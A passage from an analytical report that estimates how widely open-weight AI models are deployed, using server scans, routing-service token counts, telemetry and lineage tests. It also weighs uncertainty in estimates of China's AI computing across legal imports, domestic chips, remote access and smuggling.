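The larger problem is that servers closed to the internet may run quite different models from exposed ones. A company with a security team is more likely to put its servers behind a firewall and to own hardware that can run a large model. On the exposed hosts, 72% of the model files were compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which suits cheap hardware. Companies also use other programs, such as vLLM. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covered several of these and found 320,012 exposed services, 88,257 of them hosted by Amazon.

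Nobody knows what share of Ollama servers is exposed. The daily average would imply about 130,000 servers if one in ten were exposed, and about 13 million if one in a thousand were. Comparing the two scans by capture-recapture wouldn't help, because an unexposed server can't appear in either.

### Counting tokens at a routing service

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to more than 300 models run by over 60 providers. It records how many tokens each model reads and writes, which measures how much the model is used through OpenRouter but not how many copies exist. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens and found that open-weight models handled about a third of them by late 2025. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek's processed 14.37 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, Qwen's 5.59 trillion and Meta's Llama 3.96 trillion.

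Derivative models complicate these totals too. Models from the German company TNG accounted for 1.13 trillion tokens, and its best-known models are merges of DeepSeek models. Crediting all of TNG's tokens to DeepSeek would raise DeepSeek's total to 15.5 trillion.

Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's token counts for the ten leading open models each month. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. DeepSeek's share peaked at 75.6% in June 2025 and fell to 31.1% by January 2026, when a model that the phone maker Xiaomi had released the month before had 27.2%. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The zero means only that no Meta model was in the top ten, so people could still have been using dozens of its older models.

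OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of everyone who uses open models. English made up 83% of the tokens and simplified Chinese only 5%, so the data are weak evidence about use inside China. Over half of the open-model use was role-play and storytelling. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see local installations, companies' internal systems or much other business use. *State of AI* reports a falling share for small models, but *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that people often run these on their own computers, where OpenRouter can't count them.

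Tokens are also an uneven measure of work. In a chat, the user's software normally sends the whole conversation again with each new message, and OpenRouter's totals include this input. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, a conversation of 20 exchanges contains 4,000 tokens of text, but the model processes:

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000 tokens

Twenty separate questions of the same length would need only 4,000. A model that people use for long role-play can therefore rank far above one that answers as many short questions.

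### Telemetry and surveys

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymised data that its products send back. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts these data for differences in device access and mobile use to produce estimates for 147 economies. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions.

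A large share doesn't necessarily mean many users:

DeepSeek users = working-age population × share who use AI × DeepSeek's share

If 10% of a country's 5 million working-age people use AI, a 50% share of those users would be 250,000 people. ClickOrlando reports that Belarus and Cuba had low AI use overall.

The Chinese figure looks too high because it leaves only 11% for every other chatbot, including ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular in China. Microsoft may not track many of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals. Its data are also skewed towards desktop computers, according to Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's launch set off China's AI boom*. This skew matters because DeepSeek did well in many places where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Microsoft corrects for mobile use, but to do so it has to make assumptions about phone use that it can't observe.

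None of this data measures copies of the weights. Millions of people can use DeepSeek's chatbot through the company's own servers without downloading a model, while a hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own machines may not appear in the data. Network operators also can count connections to DeepSeek's website but not requests that stay inside a building.

Surveys can find some of the users that the main repository's download counts miss by asking developers which models they run. If 20% of 1,000 randomly chosen developers reported using a model, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. But most developer surveys rely on volunteers, and a larger sample doesn't correct for who chooses to answer. Companies may also forbid staff to discuss their systems, and respondents may not know which model is inside a product they use.

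### Tests of a model's ancestry

Lineage tests can sometimes identify a model whose developer has renamed it or hidden its origin. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the outputs of two models. They give both the same random openings and record how often the models choose the same next token:

similarity = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

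Unrelated models sometimes agree, so the test also compares the suspect with several control models. It reports a link only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with its supposed parent than with any control. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the reported links were real, and the test found 80–90% of the real links.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 160 derived models from 16 families. The test found 146 of the 160 true links. It reported one false link in 2,400 comparisons between each model and the 15 bases it didn't come from.

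Even such a low error rate can produce many false positives in a large search. Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 models, 100 of which derive from Moonshot AI's Kimi. The test would find about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 42 others, so nearly a third of the flagged models would be false positives. The error rate is also uncertain because the estimate rests on a single error. If the true rate were 0.2%, which is still plausible, about two thirds of the flagged models would be false positives.

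Similar outputs don't show which model came first. For that, Li and colleagues use a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. If A and B are the two models and W is the witness, they calculate:

overlap at A = cosine of the angle between (B − A) and (W − A)

Here B − A means the change in every weight between the two models. Models trained separately from the same parent usually move away from it in almost unrelated directions, so the angle at the parent is close to 90 degrees. The angle at a child, between the directions to the parent and to the other child, is smaller. It would be 45 degrees if both children moved equally far and exactly at right angles. The model with the lower overlap is therefore probably the parent. This rule was right for 95.3% of the pairs, judged by the ancestry developers had declared on Hugging Face.

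Comparing weights requires the files, so it can't identify a model inside an online product. Comparing outputs can, but Nikolić and colleagues tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters and didn't test cases where developers deliberately disguise a model's origin. Internet scanners can't easily use either method. Xu and colleagues, for example, avoided sending prompts to strangers' servers and relied on the model names the servers reported. Ancestry can identify a model but, like the traces of chips in weights, doesn't show how many copies exist.

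A well-known case of a hidden base model came to light through a product's settings rather than an output test. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within days, a user found a model name containing "kimi" in the settings. Cursor then confirmed the link, and one of its executives said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). After so much further training, the base might have been hard to identify with an output test.

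In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised partnership. All of Cursor's customers could therefore use a model derived from Kimi while adding few or no downloads to Kimi's count. A survey at launch would also have missed this use, because customers would have answered "Composer 2". Kimi's licence requires large commercial products to display the model's name, and clauses like this could help researchers count hidden use if companies followed them. Cursor later published its training method, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same method for Composer 2.5.

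### Three methods, three leaders

Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek each rank first on one measure. Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, compared with 476 million for Llama and, as of January, 128 million for DeepSeek, according to Lambert and Brand. The following table shows each family's share of downloads, of the models Xu and colleagues found, and of OpenRouter's tokens.

| Family | Downloads | Scan, by Ollama's labels | Scan, partly corrected | OpenRouter tokens |
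|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 61% | 37% | 33% | 23% |
| Llama | 31% | 61% | 54% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 8% | 2% | 13% | 60% |

The corrected column counts the two common DeepSeek-R1 models under DeepSeek instead of Qwen, and no longer counts SmolLM2 and the most common Mistral model under Llama. This raises DeepSeek's share sixfold but does not change the order. Many rarer models probably still have the wrong label.

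Qwen leads in downloads largely because it has many small models. Llama leads in the scan, which counts files sitting on servers, including old ones that nobody has deleted. Llama 3, from April 2024, appeared on nearly every day of the year's scans. DeepSeek leads in tokens because its main models are too large for most people to run themselves, so a few hosted copies process a large number of tokens. OpenRouter processed about 112,000 tokens per download for DeepSeek and 5,900 for Qwen, although the token and download data cover different periods.

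Lambert and Brand find that other measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. This holds for countries, since Chinese models lead American ones in both downloads and tokens, but the correlation is much weaker for individual developers.

Averaging the columns wouldn't give a better ranking, because the right weights depend on how much work happens in each place. Suppose hosted services do a share w of all the work done by these three families, in the same proportions as on OpenRouter, and private servers do the rest in the proportions of the corrected scan:

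DeepSeek's share = 0.60w + 0.13(1 − w)

Llama's share = 0.17w + 0.54(1 − w)

DeepSeek would lead if hosted services handled more than about 49% of the work, and Llama would lead if they handled less. Qwen has by far the most downloads but wouldn't come first whatever that share was. However, both samples leave out businesses that use Qwen through Alibaba's own cloud, and enough use there could put Qwen first.

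## How much does each channel add to the uncertainty?

China gets AI computing by four routes, and analysts can measure some far better than others. ChinaTalk's April 2026 supply-side count puts the total at 2.8 million H100e and gives a 90% range for each route.

| Channel | Median H100e | 90% range | Upper ÷ lower limit | Width of range | Width of total without this channel's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
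| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 | 175,000 | 1.75 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2.0 | 540,000 | 1.67 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3.0 | 1.2 million | 1.28 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 7.0 | 1.15 million | 1.33 million |

The last column assumes that the four errors are independent, in which case the widths combine roughly like this:

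width of total = √(175,000² + 540,000² + 1.2 million² + 1.15 million²) ≈ 1.76 million

On that assumption, the total would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e. ChinaTalk's published range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is much wider because it adds up the channels' lower limits and, separately, their upper limits.

Smuggling has the highest ratio, but remote access adds slightly more to the width of the total range because it is a bigger channel. An exact count of either would narrow the range by about a quarter, and exact counts of both would narrow it by two thirds. An exact count of legal imports would narrow it by less than 1%. Remote access is probably the better channel to count first, since cloud companies already know who their customers are and there is no similar record of undetected smugglers.

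### Are the ranges themselves right?

Huawei accounts for 77% of the domestic total. The nine smaller designers that ChinaTalk includes together sold nearly 1.2 million chips, but these add up to only 204,000 H100e. For at least three of the nine, the counts stop in mid-2025. Misjudging the Ascend 910C's real speed could cause a larger error. If it performs at 60% of an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, the domestic total falls by about 109,000 H100e.

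ChinaTalk's range for remote access looks too narrow. Its ends differ by a factor of 3, while King's bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e differ by a factor of 13. Bounds are meant to be wider than a 90% range, but the gap shows how much ChinaTalk's upper limit depends on its multiplier for undiscovered projects.

ChinaTalk's April median also looks too high given its later figures. In late November, ChinaTalk estimated that rented clusters able to train leading models totaled about 1.2 million H100e. It also found that sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants had added about 700,000 between January and October. That leaves roughly 500,000 at the start of the year and perhaps 700,000 by April, compared with the published April median of just over 1 million. Small rentals could explain some of the difference, but the April figure may also have included unfinished clusters.

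### How much of China's computing is hidden?

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (November 2026), Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing, and that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States agreed in December 2025 to allow their sale. Megaspeed, his main example, imported more than three times that many Nvidia chips.

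ChinaTalk's April medians give a similar share:

hidden share = (452,000 + 1,026,000) ÷ 2.84 million ≈ 52%

The share could range from 32% to 77%, though. The low figure combines the low ends of the two hidden channels with the high ends of the other two, and the high figure does the opposite.

The estimated share from remote access alone has also changed abruptly. On 17 November, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put it at two-fifths of China's computing, and a week later ChinaTalk's new model put it at about a fifth. Movements of chips could not explain so large a change in a week. If 1.2 million rented H100e are a fifth of the total, China has about 6 million, more than twice the April figure. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's 2026 output, plus smuggling at its 2025 rate, would explain only about 1.3 million of the increase, so ChinaTalk probably raised its estimates for other channels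 as well.

If the total is 6 million, Grunewald's "almost half" would require around 1.5 million smuggled H100e, near the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate, the hidden share would be closer to 38%.

The share also depends on what the computing is for. ChinaTalk's new model puts rentals at a third, not a fifth, of the computing that could train leading models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. The H100e also leaves out Blackwells' ability to do 4-bit arithmetic at about twice their 8-bit speed, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains. If half of the hidden computing in the April count came from Blackwells, doubling their weight would raise the hidden share from 52% to 62%.

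### Rule changes, enforcement and incentives

The ranges above mostly describe noise, meaning errors that could go either way. A channel's legal status can also cause bias, which pushes estimates in one direction. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces noise but not bias.

#### When the rules change

The ratio of smuggled to legal chips in one year may not hold in the next, because a new rule can move buyers from one channel to the other. ChinaTalk's April count has almost exactly one smuggled H100e for each legally imported one. Applying that ratio to the 40,000 H200s in Grunewald's estimate gives about 40,000 smuggled H100e over the same period, which is probably far too low because a shortage of legal chips gives buyers more reason to smuggle.

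Permission to sell is also a poor guide to sales. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated in March that the new American rule could allow exports of up to 1 million H200s, 25 times as many as Grunewald thinks arrived. According to Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026), American regulators had approved sales to some Chinese companies, but Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies buy the chips. Epoch AI notes that China similarly restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its own restrictions in July 2025, and that it's unclear whether demand for smuggled chips then recovered.

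The November 2026 rule on rentals is likely to change how buyers get chips again. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent early that month, after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, according to ChinaTalk, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Counting announced projects and applying the old multiplier would now overstate rentals abroad.

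Some of the demand may go to Chinese chips. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Tencent may move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget of at least $4.2 billion to domestic suppliers. Those suppliers can't expand quickly enough to meet all the demand, so some of the lost computing power may not be replaced through any channel. Chinese companies could also rent more chips inside the United States, where the new rule doesn't apply.

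#### When investigators look harder

Known cases can rise because detection improves, even if smuggling doesn't increase. Suppose smugglers bring in 400,000 H100e every year and investigators raise the share they detect from 20% to 40%. The detected amount rises from 80,000 to 160,000 H100e. An analyst who keeps dividing by 20% would wrongly conclude that smuggling had doubled to 800,000.

News can also change the estimate for a year that is already over. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it. Raising the estimate was reasonable if the old one had missed a large scheme, but the increase does not show whether smuggling was growing.

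Enforcement can also reduce the number of known cases while smuggling continues at the same rate. If smugglers respond by using smaller shipments and more intermediaries, investigators may detect a smaller share of the trade.

#### When the people who know have a stake

Nvidia has the best records of who bought its chips, but evidence of diversion could reduce its sales. After its audit failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them by visiting more warehouses. Grunewald notes that it hasn't said how many it found there. He also cites a report that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, the Megaspeed case drops out of Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips, which would fall by nearly 30%, from 530,000 to roughly 380,000 H100e. The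 drop would be that large because the model scales up every known case to allow for undetected smuggling.

Nvidia has the opposite incentive with Chinese chips, to overstate their supply, because plentiful local supply would make export controls look pointless. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, argued on a podcast that China already has enough computing for leading AI models, and said it makes 60% or more of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk replied that such a figure includes chips for cars and washing machines, which can't be used for leading AI models.

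Chinese laboratories have reasons to underreport how much computing they use. A low figure makes a model look efficient and attracts less attention from export-control officials. ChinaTalk therefore multiplied DeepSeek's disclosed training time by 1.5, though that factor is a guess. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings show Moonshot AI renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the filings. Resellers have reason to overstate their stock, because a large stock impresses customers.

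Officials who defend the controls may prefer a low figure for Huawei, while those who want more money for enforcement may prefer a high one for smuggling. Advocates choose their assumptions too, though not always in their own favour. McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025. He called this "very aggressive" and double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had already published a similar number. He calculates that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power, so his argument doesn't depend on a lower count.

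Analysts may also benefit from publishing a striking number. SemiAnalysis sells access to the model behind its 1.5-gigawatt smuggling figure. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure without a breakdown by chip. The figure may still be right, but outsiders can't check how much of it comes from evidence and how much from assumptions.

These incentives bias the estimates in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. If laboratories report half of their rented chips and resellers claim twice the stock they have, the rental estimate will be too low and the smuggling estimate too high, though the total might still look reasonable.

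### Do three similar estimates confirm one another?

CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have all published smuggling estimates with overlapping ranges, but the estimates aren't independent. The two later ones borrowed from CNAS, and all three relied on many of the same newspaper investigations. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald and Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for their feedback.

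A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. For n equally uncertain estimates:

equivalent number of independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The table applies the formula to three estimates, each with an upper limit seven times its lower limit, like ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling, and averages them on a logarithmic scale.

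| Correlation between errors | Three estimates are worth | Upper ÷ lower limit of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

If the three estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the second and third together add only 15% to the information in the first. Nobody has measured the real correlation. For 2024, it is close to 1 between CNAS and ChinaTalk because ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS median. Epoch AI's estimate is more independent because it also uses individual diversion cases, but those cases also came from reporters and prosecutors.

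The estimates agree less on smuggling's share of China's computing capacity. CNAS (2025) calculated that smuggled chips made up a median of 6% of the inference capacity and 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. Smuggling is 16% of ChinaTalk's total and about a third of Epoch AI's. These shares differ mostly because their denominators differ. CNAS's percentages cover one year's acquisitions, ChinaTalk's total includes rented chips, and Epoch AI's excludes them.

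Evidence that doesn't start from known cases is a better check. Nanos and colleagues find in trade statistics that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. That gap alone proves little, because the two countries follow different rules on origin and some of the goods are ordinary servers.

The prices are stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for Malaysian and Indonesian trade, far too much for ordinary servers. They put the value of this trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026. If all of that money went to eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it would buy about 220,000 chips, not far from Epoch AI's median of 280,000 for 2025. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the average price includes some ordinary machines, but the two figures are unlikely to be wrong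 for the same reason.

The records that C4ADS (2026) searched are also independent of the press, but its minimum counts can't confirm the size of anyone's total.

ChinaTalk later described its supply and workload totals as converging on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. Those figures are the two central estimates, and the gap between them is far narrower than the supply-side range. Correcting the workload total for double counting also removes most of the agreement.

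### The same channels for models

For open-weight models, the error in the authorised channel comes from converting file requests into an estimate of running copies. Hugging Face can log every request, so a more accurate log wouldn't reduce this error.

Suppose exactly 10,000 users download a model. 9,900 of them run one copy each, and the other 100 are companies that each run between 10 and 1,000 copies. The number of running copies is then between 10,900 and 109,900. The upper limit is about ten times the lower one, a wider spread than for smuggled chips, even though the download count is exact and only 1% of users run an unknown number of copies.

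That example assumes researchers know how many companies copy the model and the maximum number of copies each one runs. In practice they know neither, and no published study gives an agreed range for copying inside companies or for leaked weights. Factory output limits the total number of chips, but nothing similar limits the number of copies of a model.

Legal status also biases model counts. When China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, users there had reason to turn to ModelScope and mirrors, so a fall in Hugging Face's Chinese traffic wouldn't have shown that fewer people were using the models. A wider internet scan can find more servers even if no new ones have appeared. Developers want high download counts, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may prefer not to disclose that.

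Agreement between popularity rankings can mislead in the same way as agreement between smuggling estimates. Different dashboards may rank the same model first, but if they all use Hugging Face's counter, a fault in that counter would affect them all.
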